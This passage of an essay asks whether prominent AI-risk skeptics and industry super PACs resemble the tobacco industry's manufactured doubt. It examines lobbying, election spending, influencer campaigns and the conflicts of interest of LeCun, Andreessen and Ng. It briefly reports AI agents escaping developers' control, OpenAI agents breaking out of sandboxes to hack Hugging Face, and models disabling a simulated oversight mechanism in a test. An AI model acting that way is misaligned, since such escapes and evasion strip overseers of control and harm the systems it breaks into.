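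The worry about open models was fairer. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled, but it remained unclear how far reasonable care required a developer to foresee what other people would do with a downloaded model. Someone who feared AI could still oppose the bill for that reason.

A few of the bill's opponents did question the hazard. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had written in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a "category error". That same year, the firm told a British House of Lords committee that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, which is that people can't see how AI models reach their conclusions. This was false, and it made the technology look safer than it was. Researchers had made some progress on the problem but were far from solving it. No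 other statement in the public record of AI lobbying comes as close to what tobacco companies said about smoking, though there is no evidence that anyone at the firm knew the claim was false.

The companies disagreed about the bill. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, wrote in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

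Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He asked for more evidence and objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He also agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The bill's opponents got the veto they wanted, but Newsom did not endorse any doubt about the risk. It is hard to tell how much the opponents' lobbying influenced him, since several members of Congress from his own party, including Nancy Pelosi, had also asked him to reject the bill or criticised it.

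### Leading the Future and its rivals

A year later, some of the same people who had lobbied against one bill began trying to influence which legislators were elected. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, launched it in August 2025, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025). The other early backers were the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. Leading the Future said it had amassed $100 million and would oppose candidates it thought did not support AI's growth. Meta announced a separate super PAC for California at the same time.

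Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a group of political committees that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish its critics in Congress and reward its supporters in both parties. Josh Vlasto, one of the two people running Leading the Future, had been Fairshake's spokesman.

Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic voters and American Mission for Republican ones. It also funds Build American AI, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's central demand as a single national framework that would override state laws. The industry argues that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage.

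The main opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and much of its known funding comes from Anthropic. It consists of a non-profit called Public First Action and three super PACs.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with national rules overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known industry donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, Greg and Anna Brockman, Conway, Lonsdale, Perplexity | Anthropic ($40 million, not for use in elections); its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
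| Total raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026, including affiliated groups | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spent on primaries by the end of June 2026 | Over $24 million | About $20 million |
| Part that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

The two networks gave the totals to Axios, which published them in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The spending figures appear in an account of the two networks posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

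Leading the Future's $140 million total probably overstates the money it received. It reported $50.1 million in donations for 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), and another $25 million for the first three months of 2026, or about $75 million in all, plus anything it raised that spring. It had spent about $52 million by the end of October, and the network finished the election with a little over $20 million. These figures are consistent with the $140 million total only if much of it was pledges or money in groups that file no public reports.

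Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the super PAC never received $25 million from Brockman, who withdrew the donation after a backlash among OpenAI's staff. They also reported that Conway regretted donating at all. The super PAC took in no new donations between July and September.

The most quoted figure for the whole industry comes from *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that wants tighter limits on political money. It counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 elections. The Center treats this as one industry buying influence, and explicitly includes Anthropic. But Anthropic's money went to a group that wants more regulation, so the $180 million should not be quoted as the amount spent on a campaign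 against AI safety.

In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, puts Leading the Future's funding at $125 million and Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action at $40 million. On those figures, roughly a quarter of the $165 million went to the side that wants stronger safeguards. If Leading the Future actually received only about $75 million, the share would be just over a third. Public First Action also says it raised another $40 million or more from donors it has mostly not named.

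### Alex Bores and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. The group's two leaders accused Bores of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back the country's lead on "AI jobs and innovation", according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. They did not claim that the dangers the law addressed were imaginary.

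Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million on this one Democratic primary. Roughly $8 million went to opposing Bores and the rest to supporting him, so the safety side lost despite outspending its opponents by a wide margin. Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future an ally, because the winner in June, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

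Leading the Future then became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of Leading the Future's later spending went to candidates who were almost certain to win, which can earn some goodwill but doesn't change who sits in Congress.

Among competitive races, it spent the most backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports spending of $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". That night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

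The $250 million in White's title is mostly cryptocurrency money. According to White's tracker, AI super PACs of all kinds have spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The safety committees also had mixed results. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, but it had also put $960,000 into the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who lost in November. Two smaller groups spent money on the same side. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had helped in her primary, and she lost. Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted and Roger Marshall, according to Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*. Both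 lost, Husted despite more than $64 million of cryptocurrency money on his side. Republicans did badly generally in the election, so it would be rash to credit any AI committee with these results.

### What the money paid people to say

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns from the two networks and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. Public First's committees did the same, supporting a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with messages aimed at voters who liked or disliked Trump.

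A tobacco company that paid for an advertisement in 1954 wanted to make readers less sure that smoking was harmful. The McAdams and Gober advertisements could not have had that effect on anyone's view of AI, so they weren't manufactured doubt. They were meant to put a friendly person in Congress, which did not require voters to have any opinion about the technology. This is a reason to worry about money in politics, and perhaps a serious one.

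Some of the spending did concern AI. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, bought an advertisement in Kansas that praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". Build American AI campaigned against "state-by-state AI rules" and gave supporters a template letter asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations", according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. On the other side, Public First Action ran advertisements asking voters to tell New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer to "stand strong for AI safeguards".

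The campaign was least open on social media. In the spring of 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that vendors working for Build American AI were offering influencers on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 a video for content about the threat from China. The Tech Oversight Project's press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) summarises her report. The group campaigns against large technology companies, and the release uses heated language. If Lorenz is right, viewers took paid messages for the influencers' own opinions. But the messages were about Chinese competition, and someone can fear both China's AI programme and an AI catastrophe.

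Another operation was a news website largely written by AI. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, describes how the site sent emails under invented reporters' names, including one to Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode. Tyler Johnston, who monitors AI companies, traced the site to consulting firms connected to Leading the Future's network. More than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy. A fake newsroom is much closer to the tobacco industry's methods than an advertisement for a congressman is. However, the site is linked to Leading the Future through its consultants, which doesn't show that its donors ordered the site or knew about it.

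### The arguments that reach the news

Besides running election advertisements, companies make arguments in public debate. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for signs of regulatory capture. They first listed 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences. Two people then independently marked the mechanisms they found in each article. After discussing their disagreements, they settled on 249 instances.

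About half of the articles contained at least one reason that companies and officials gave for weaker rules. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 per cent of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15 per cent. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in a race, came third, and competitiveness came fourth.

Birhane and colleagues group the reasons into 11 recurring narratives, and none of them is that the dangers of AI are unreal. The closest is that lawmakers don't understand the technology. "Undermining risks/harms" is one of the 27 mechanisms, so the researchers were looking for it, but it covers every kind of harm from AI, including discrimination and breaches of privacy, not just catastrophe.

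Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum because they seemed relevant to capture. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters for coverage of the European Union's AI law and three international summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but 3 per cent of the Reuters ones, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. The forum figures therefore reflect what the researchers found striking more than how common these practices are.

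The judgments were also difficult to make. Before discussing their answers, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had none in common. Discussion can correct oversights, but a different pair of readers might well have reached a different total. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether it affects laws.

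The University of Edinburgh, where one of the researchers works, opened its announcement of the results, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, by saying that AI companies use techniques similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. That is true of lobbying, political donations and research funding, but most large industries do these things, including many whose products are not especially dangerous. The resemblance therefore gives little reason to think that AI companies are hiding a hazard.

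The study also counts the companies that warn about AI as part of the problem. Birhane and colleagues include Anthropic and OpenAI in "Big AI", and two of the mechanisms they list are exaggerating what AI can do and posing as a guardian of safety. An advocate who cites the 249 instances against skeptics is relying on the work of researchers who would probably accuse both sides.

### Ten thousand posts against AI safety

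The best evidence of a campaign aimed at the risk itself comes from social media in September 2026. A researcher's resignation from Anthropic that month drew enormous attention to the dangers of AI, and many hostile posts followed. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 of these posts from Twitter and identify several dozen accounts spreading the message. He then sorted those accounts' posts into nine lines of attack.

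Several of the nine attack people. Posters called effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much work on AI risk, a "doomer cult", and linked AI safety to the "woke left". They also attacked METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Posters made an ordinary policy argument too, that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. According to Johnston, the underlying message was that worries about AI are unfounded and part of a paid influence campaign. Around the same time, President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

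This is denial of the risk, the politicized skepticism that Baum forecast in 2018. It is less certain who was behind it. Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts tied to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and two other groups that oppose regulation, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. But people with no known tie to the industry also posted heavily, such as the technology commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who runs a health website. Some critics on the left, including Jim Stewartson, joined in because they think AI companies invent the danger to make their products sound powerful.

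Johnston has an interest of his own. He founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, and OpenAI had subpoenaed it in 2025. That is a reason to check how he chose the accounts he names, but not to dismiss his findings, since anyone can look at what those accounts posted.

Johnston looked for accounts that were promoting the backlash and then checked which had industry ties. This method can show that people connected to the industry took part, but not what share of that month's critics of AI safety they made up. It also can't show coordination. All nine lines of attack rose sharply just after the resignation, which would be expected if someone had given an order or if many people who disliked AI safety were reacting to the same news. To tell the two apart, Johnston would need messages between the posters, or evidence that they used the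 same wording before it was public. Searching for posts supporting AI safety in the same weeks would also have helped, because it would probably have turned up many people who work for safety groups.

Johnston partly concedes this, writing that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. But he objects that the people making accusations about money have financial backing too. The evidence supports his objection. It also supports a modest version of the amplification charge, because accounts with large audiences and industry ties spread views that other people already held.

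### Three of the five marks

Of the five marks of manufactured doubt, three concern how a campaign is run, and the political record bears on each of them.

AI clearly has an *organised campaign*, since Leading the Future announced its aims and backers in a press release. An important difference from the tobacco industry's campaign is that cigarette companies mostly kept a common front for decades, whereas AI companies had split publicly by August 2024, and by 2026 one of the largest was funding the opposition. A voter who heard from one network had a reasonable chance of hearing from the other.

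*Concealed funding* is more complicated. Federal records show Leading the Future's main donors, but it is harder to find out where the money goes. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission were hiding their spending behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Each had sent more than 90 per cent of its spending to a single Delaware company, and the two companies were registered on the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). By October the sum had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's reporting.

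If the complaint is right, the committees illegally hid who received their money, but they didn't hide who gave it. The tobacco companies' special accounts hid the source, which a reader needs to know to decide how far to trust a scientist. Build American AI's use of influencers is closer to the tobacco case, because viewers couldn't see that the influencers were being paid. Voters also wouldn't guess from the names Think Big and American Mission that these super PACs had anything to do with AI, though the same is true of Public First's two committees, which are called Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values.

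The safety side hides more of its donors. Public First Action, the main source of money for its super PACs, is a non-profit that can keep its donors secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that Leading the Future does not use such a group as its main tool for elections. Transformer is sympathetic to AI safety, which makes the criticism more persuasive.

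Anthropic also let a false impression stand about the $20 million it gave Public First Action early in 2026. Newspapers reported that the money would help elect candidates, but Anthropic had barred its use in federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that neither Anthropic nor the recipient had disclosed this until a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law on government contractors. The restriction probably matters less than it seems, because $20 million for educating the public frees other donations for campaigning. But it means other donors paid for the group's election advertisements, and the public mostly doesn't know who they are.

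The evidence for an *unchanging message* is weakest. Leading the Future asked for national rules in place of state ones from its launch, but it was only 15 months old at the time of the elections, which is too short a time to show much. Its main message, that the United States should try to stay ahead of China, would also be hard for new evidence to overturn. Laboratory results can't settle that question as they can settle whether smoke causes tumours in mice.

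The super PAC's behaviour changed in 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. In the autumn it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. According to a Reuters report that Koltai cites, Brockman was by then publicly urging safeguards for AI while the group he had funded opposed regulation. Hashim and Irwin think the super PAC had misjudged voters, who overwhelmingly want rules. That seems likelier than a change of mind about the danger, and Moran was expected to win anyway. Even so, the spending is a difference from the tobacco companies, which never paid to re-elect a congressman who wanted the power to shut down cigarette factories.

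## Judging individual skeptics

In 2024 Yann LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* ran the remark under a headline calling it the attitude to expect from "any company with so much skin in the AI game". Meta did employ LeCun at the time, so he had a motive. The article has no evidence that the motive explains his opinion, and the mouthpiece charge needs some. These five questions are a way of looking for it:

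1. *Did the view come before the tie?* A salary can't have created an opinion that someone already held, though it may discourage them from changing it, and a company may have hired them because of it.
2. *Does the funder gain from this particular claim?* An employer may profit from one of a person's opinions and lose from another.
3. *Did the speaker disclose the tie?* Listeners can allow for an interest they know about.
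4. *Does the view follow the evidence or the employer?* It helps to look at what the person says after new evidence, after a change of job, or when the employer would prefer silence.
5. *Can a listener check the argument without trusting the speaker?* If so, the tie matters much less.

The answers can't reveal what anyone privately believes, and a person who does well on all five may still be wrong about AI.

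### What LeCun argues

LeCun set out his main argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They wrote that intelligence helps an animal or a machine reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Animals want to survive because natural selection favoured those that did, and among primates intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others. AI didn't evolve this way, they argued, so an intelligent machine need not want power. Intelligent animals don't always form hierarchies either. Orangutans, which are among the most intelligent, live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants live together without a clear hierarchy.

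The usual objection is that a machine could be dangerous without wanting power for its own sake. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, raised this objection in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). He was answering a Facebook post in which LeCun said a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. Muehlhauser said he knew of nobody who feared a malevolent machine, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a system told to optimise some things will often push everything else to extremes. For example, a machine told only to cut a factory's costs would poison the nearby river whenever that saved money. Geoffrey Hinton similarly said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026)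 that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself intermediate goals will realise that it needs to survive.

LeCun has answered this too. In a public Facebook exchange with Russell in 2019, he said that engineers could add safeguards to a machine's objectives and would have to be very foolish not to. He gave more of his case in the interview that Koçak and colleagues broke down into premises. He wants AI systems that pursue explicit objectives within built-in limits such as "obey humans". He also expects many groups to build advanced AI at the same time, so that people can use the good systems against any that go rogue. He had proposed something similar in the 2016 Facebook post, a specialised AI to destroy a malevolent one, but he marked that post as not really serious, whereas he now makes the argument in earnest. Finally, he thinks everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks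 manipulative messages from other systems, much as a spam filter does.

People can examine all of this without trusting LeCun. Engineers can test whether a working system follows a rule to obey humans. His claim that each person's assistant will be at least as smart as the AI attacking it is a forecast, and his endorsement is little evidence for it.

His position used to be less absolute than his language suggested. City AM's *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* quotes him as saying that a catastrophe was not impossible but people "would have to be very stupid to let that happen". A commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* likewise took him to mean that the problem looks manageable, so developers should go ahead and reconsider if things look bad.

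In June 2023, Yann LeCun told reporters in Paris that the idea of AI posing a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but said this was many years away and that they would still run in a data centre with an off switch. He compared worrying about their safety to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. The comparison is partly fair, because nobody can design detailed safeguards for an unknown machine. But engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, and an AI catastrophe might leave nobody alive to study it.

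### LeCun at Meta

LeCun distrusted grand claims about AI, and suspected money was behind them, before he worked for Meta. The company, then called Facebook, put him in charge of its AI research in December 2013, according to the Computer History Museum's *Yann LeCun*. A few months earlier, he had published an open letter complaining that hype had killed AI about four times in five decades, because people made wild claims, "often to impress potential investors". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted the letter in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014).

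Doubting that AI is as capable as people say is different from doubting that it could ever be dangerous. LeCun was discussing existential risk in public by 2014, after he had joined Facebook. He told Reddit users that machines capable of posing such a risk were still very far off, but that people had to take the problem very seriously. This was much milder than what he said in 2023. An accuser could say that nine years at Facebook had hardened his view, but he may also just have grown impatient as the warnings became far more common.

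LeCun never hid his job at Facebook. The biographical note on *Yann LeCun*, Scientific American's page listing his work, names both Facebook and New York University.

Meta gained from some of what LeCun said. It released many open models, and a law like SB 1047 might have discouraged such releases. LeCun argued against keeping research "under lock and key". In October 2023 he said that the real catastrophe would be a small number of companies controlling AI (Love, 2023, *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*).

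However, Meta gained nothing from LeCun's opinion of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) summarises a public interview that July in which LeCun, still at Meta, defended calling them a "dead end" on the way to human-level AI. He said they were useful but could not understand the physical world, remember things over long periods, reason or plan. Meta was then spending enormous sums on language models and offering some researchers as much as $100 million to join.

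LeCun later told the *Financial Times* that many people at Meta would have liked him to stop saying this. "My integrity as a scientist cannot allow me to do this," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This is the nearest he has come to answering the mouthpiece charge. He said it after resigning, but the July interview confirms that he criticised the technology while still employed by Meta. Someone who publicly disparages his employer's main investment is not an obvious mouthpiece. However, his doubts about catastrophe caused him no trouble at Meta, so the episode is weaker evidence that he formed those doubts independently.

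### LeCun after Meta

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* describes a growing split with the company, which had given control of its AI strategy to others and tightened the rules on what researchers could publish. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI), is developing "world models", which learn from video and other data about physical surroundings instead of mainly from text. LeCun thinks these models will be able to predict the effects of their actions and therefore plan.

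If LeCun had played down the danger to please Meta, he might have softened his position after leaving the company, but he did not. In October 2026 he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Later that month he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and opposed calls to slow development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

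But the view also suits his new company, AMI, which is a bet that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. An investor who thought OpenAI or Anthropic was about to build a superintelligence would have little reason to fund it. Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, reported that Meta would be a partner but not an investor. Gizmodo's *Yann LeCun Leaves Meta to Create ‘Independent Entity’* reported that Meta will have access to AMI's innovations, so his tie to Meta has not ended entirely.

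AMI has raised more than $1 billion. Global Finance's *Ex-Meta Chief AI Scientist Launches Startup* lists its investors as including the chip company Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota, Jeff Bezos's investment firm and former Google head Eric Schmidt. Nvidia would lose sales if governments slowed AI down. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says there is a "0% chance" of AI doomsday. Taken literally, a probability of zero means that no evidence could change his mind.

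It would therefore be much easier to tell whether LeCun holds his view out of conviction or for money if he had left Meta for a job where the view cost him money, rather than for AMI. He also has a reputation to protect, because he has said the same thing in public for a decade.

LeCun's stake in AMI would give him a reason to call language models dangerous and a reason to call them harmless, so it is a weak explanation for either claim. A company that promises controllable AI could profit from fear of its competitors' products, and LeCun has said that language models can't have the kind of explicit limits he wants to build. But in Seoul he said that developers could tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, which helps his competitors.

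LeCun himself accuses others of having financial motives. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he advised, "Don't listen to CEOs," because they have a "vested interest" in making their own products seem powerful. The advice applies to him too, because although he is AMI's executive chairman, not its chief executive, the company is worth more if its competitors' products disappoint. In June he warned that AI labs faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised prices (Constantin, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, 2026). He also told Axios that people should ask economists, not AI executives, about AI's effect on jobs, and then called the idea that AI will eliminate 20 per cent of them "ridiculously stupid".

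LeCun has been harsher about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* quotes him suggesting that Amodei, who warns about AI while building it, either was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a superiority complex.

LeCun's response to new evidence is more revealing than any of this. He told Forlini that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed OpenAI's "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off computer environments meant to contain the agents, and said that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

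This may well be right, but it weakens LeCun's own case. In 2016 he thought a disaster unlikely because it would take many stupid mistakes and no regard for safety. In 2023 he said that if developers realise a system isn't safe, "you just don't build it". By his own account, one of the leading companies has since made mistakes of that kind. Russell had warned about this sort of failure, in which a machine does what people asked, with results they did not want. LeCun can fairly reply that breaking into a company's computers is very far from killing everyone, and that better engineering would have prevented the break-in. Still, he sounds as confident as before, even though one of his reasons for confidence is now weaker.

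He seems to have adjusted his view of what AI can do. In May he told Axios that the tools were "still not very good at reasoning". In Seoul in October he said current AI only reproduced existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, which are large exceptions.

LeCun has a conflict of interest now and had a different one before. He disclosed both, and he defied his then-employer over language models. Money may have influenced his unchanged conclusion about catastrophe, but pride or a sincere belief in his argument would explain it just as well.

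### Marc Andreessen and Andrew Ng

Marc Andreessen's interest is easier to see. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argues that AI won't decide to kill anyone because it is code that people build, own and control, not a living thing that evolved to fight for survival. This doesn't answer Russell's objection, because a chess program isn't alive either, but it will take an opponent's queen if that helps it win. Andreessen also complains that people who warn of catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and don't say what would prove them wrong. It is reasonable to ask for both, and he could ask the same of his own optimistic claims.

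Andreessen's essay then discusses motives, using a distinction from the history of Prohibition, when "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was harmful and "bootleggers" profited from the ban. His bootleggers include AI executives who want regulation to protect them from competitors. They also include many researchers who study AI risk for a living. "They are paid to be doomers," he writes of the researchers, and he thinks readers should judge their statements accordingly.

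By the same reasoning, readers should discount a venture investor's optimism. When Andreessen wrote the essay, his firm owned parts of many AI companies and he sat on Meta's board. Both facts were public, and the essay appeared on the firm's website. But he doesn't address what the firm stood to gain, and he answers the charge only by making it against the other side. He had been investing in software companies for well over a decade, so there is no earlier period without such a stake to compare his views with.

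Even so, not all of his financial interests favored his argument. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Andreessen Horowitz was among the firms buying shares in OpenAI, a company that would have gained from the protective rules he was attacking. The word "mouthpiece" also fits him badly, because he is a funder himself. He and his firm later paid for a political campaign that matched the essay. He might have done that whether he believed every word of the essay or cared only about his investments. In either case, his word alone should count for very little.

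The computer scientist Andrew Ng has doubted the danger since at least 2015, when he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His industry ties are public, and they are older than that statement, which is his best-known on the subject. At the time he was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and he had earlier helped to found Google's main AI research team. He now runs a company that teaches AI courses and a fund that starts AI companies, and he joined Amazon's board in 2024.

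Most of Ng's business ties give him a reason to want fast development and light rules. Amazon is a partial exception because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, whose leaders warn of catastrophe. It isn't obvious what Ng would say if he were repeating what suited Amazon.

In September 2026 Ng called the warnings science fiction and a public relations wave meant to shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He had told a US Senate forum much the same in 2023. Like Andreessen, he has mostly responded to talk of interests by accusing others of acting on theirs. In 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear because they would rather not compete with open models.

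But Ng has also tried to check the claim himself. In his newsletter in 2023, he described giving GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, a fake software command for starting a nuclear war. He told the model to reduce carbon emissions and said that people were their biggest cause. Over many attempts with different wording, it never used the command, and instead suggested things like a publicity campaign about climate change.

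Anyone with access to the model could have repeated this, which is an advantage over an executive's assurance. But it is weak evidence about later systems, because some newer models have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism in a laboratory test. Ng's public conclusion has stayed the same since 2015, even though the models have changed greatly. As with LeCun, the reason could be stubbornness, a vested interest, or an argument he still finds convincing.

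### Skeptics who attack the industry

The merchants-of-doubt comparison fits poorly when a skeptic spends much of their time criticising AI companies. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor, who studied with him there, wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), about products that don't do what their sellers promise. One of its main targets is software marketed as able to predict which job applicants will do well or which defendants will commit another crime.

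Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* explains why they doubt catastrophe. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They argue that a system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would fail at smaller tasks first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. This argument depends on companies noticing the early failures and waiting until they have fixed them, which competition may discourage. Readers can assess the reasoning without knowing anything about Narayanan and Kapoor.

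Kapoor worked at Facebook before his doctorate and says so in his biographies. Neither he nor Narayanan is known to have a financial stake in a frontier AI company. Narayanan wrote the article on evidence-based policy with sixteen others, but he is not one of the five whose company ties Casper and colleagues found missing from it.

The two men oppose restricting who may develop powerful models, a position AI companies can profit from. They also support incident reporting and whistleblower protections, which companies have less reason to like. If a lobbyist quoted only the first position, the amplification charge would apply to the lobbyist, and neither man would have done anything wrong.

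Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, go further. They and two colleagues wrote a 2021 paper describing language models as "stochastic parrots", which stitch together likely sequences of words without understanding them. Gebru helped lead an AI ethics team at Google, which objected to the paper before publication. She left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. She later founded a research institute with money from charities including the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

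Bender and Gebru think talk of future superintelligence makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. In 2023, when many researchers called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on the parrots paper responded with a statement asking for laws to make companies document their training data and disclose when a machine has produced a text or an image. Bender and Gebru doubt that very capable AI is close, but they don't doubt the need for regulation, so neither the charge of speaking for the industry nor the charge of trying to delay regulation fits them well. There is no public evidence that either of them currently has a stake in an AI company. They may still be wrong about what language models can do, and Gebru's dispute with Google is not evidence on that point.

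Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* combines the two positions even more plainly. Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. He says the labs' hope that AI will improve itself is a story futurists have told since the 1960s. The age of an idea doesn't show that it is false, and much of this part of his argument rests on his own technical judgment.

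But he also calls OpenAI's experiments before the Hugging Face attack "reckless" and compares them to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one won't crash. He thinks the labs take such risks because they believe in superintelligence, and he wants outside intervention because he doesn't expect them to reform. He has no documented tie to an AI company, and most of his essay would be of no use to one.

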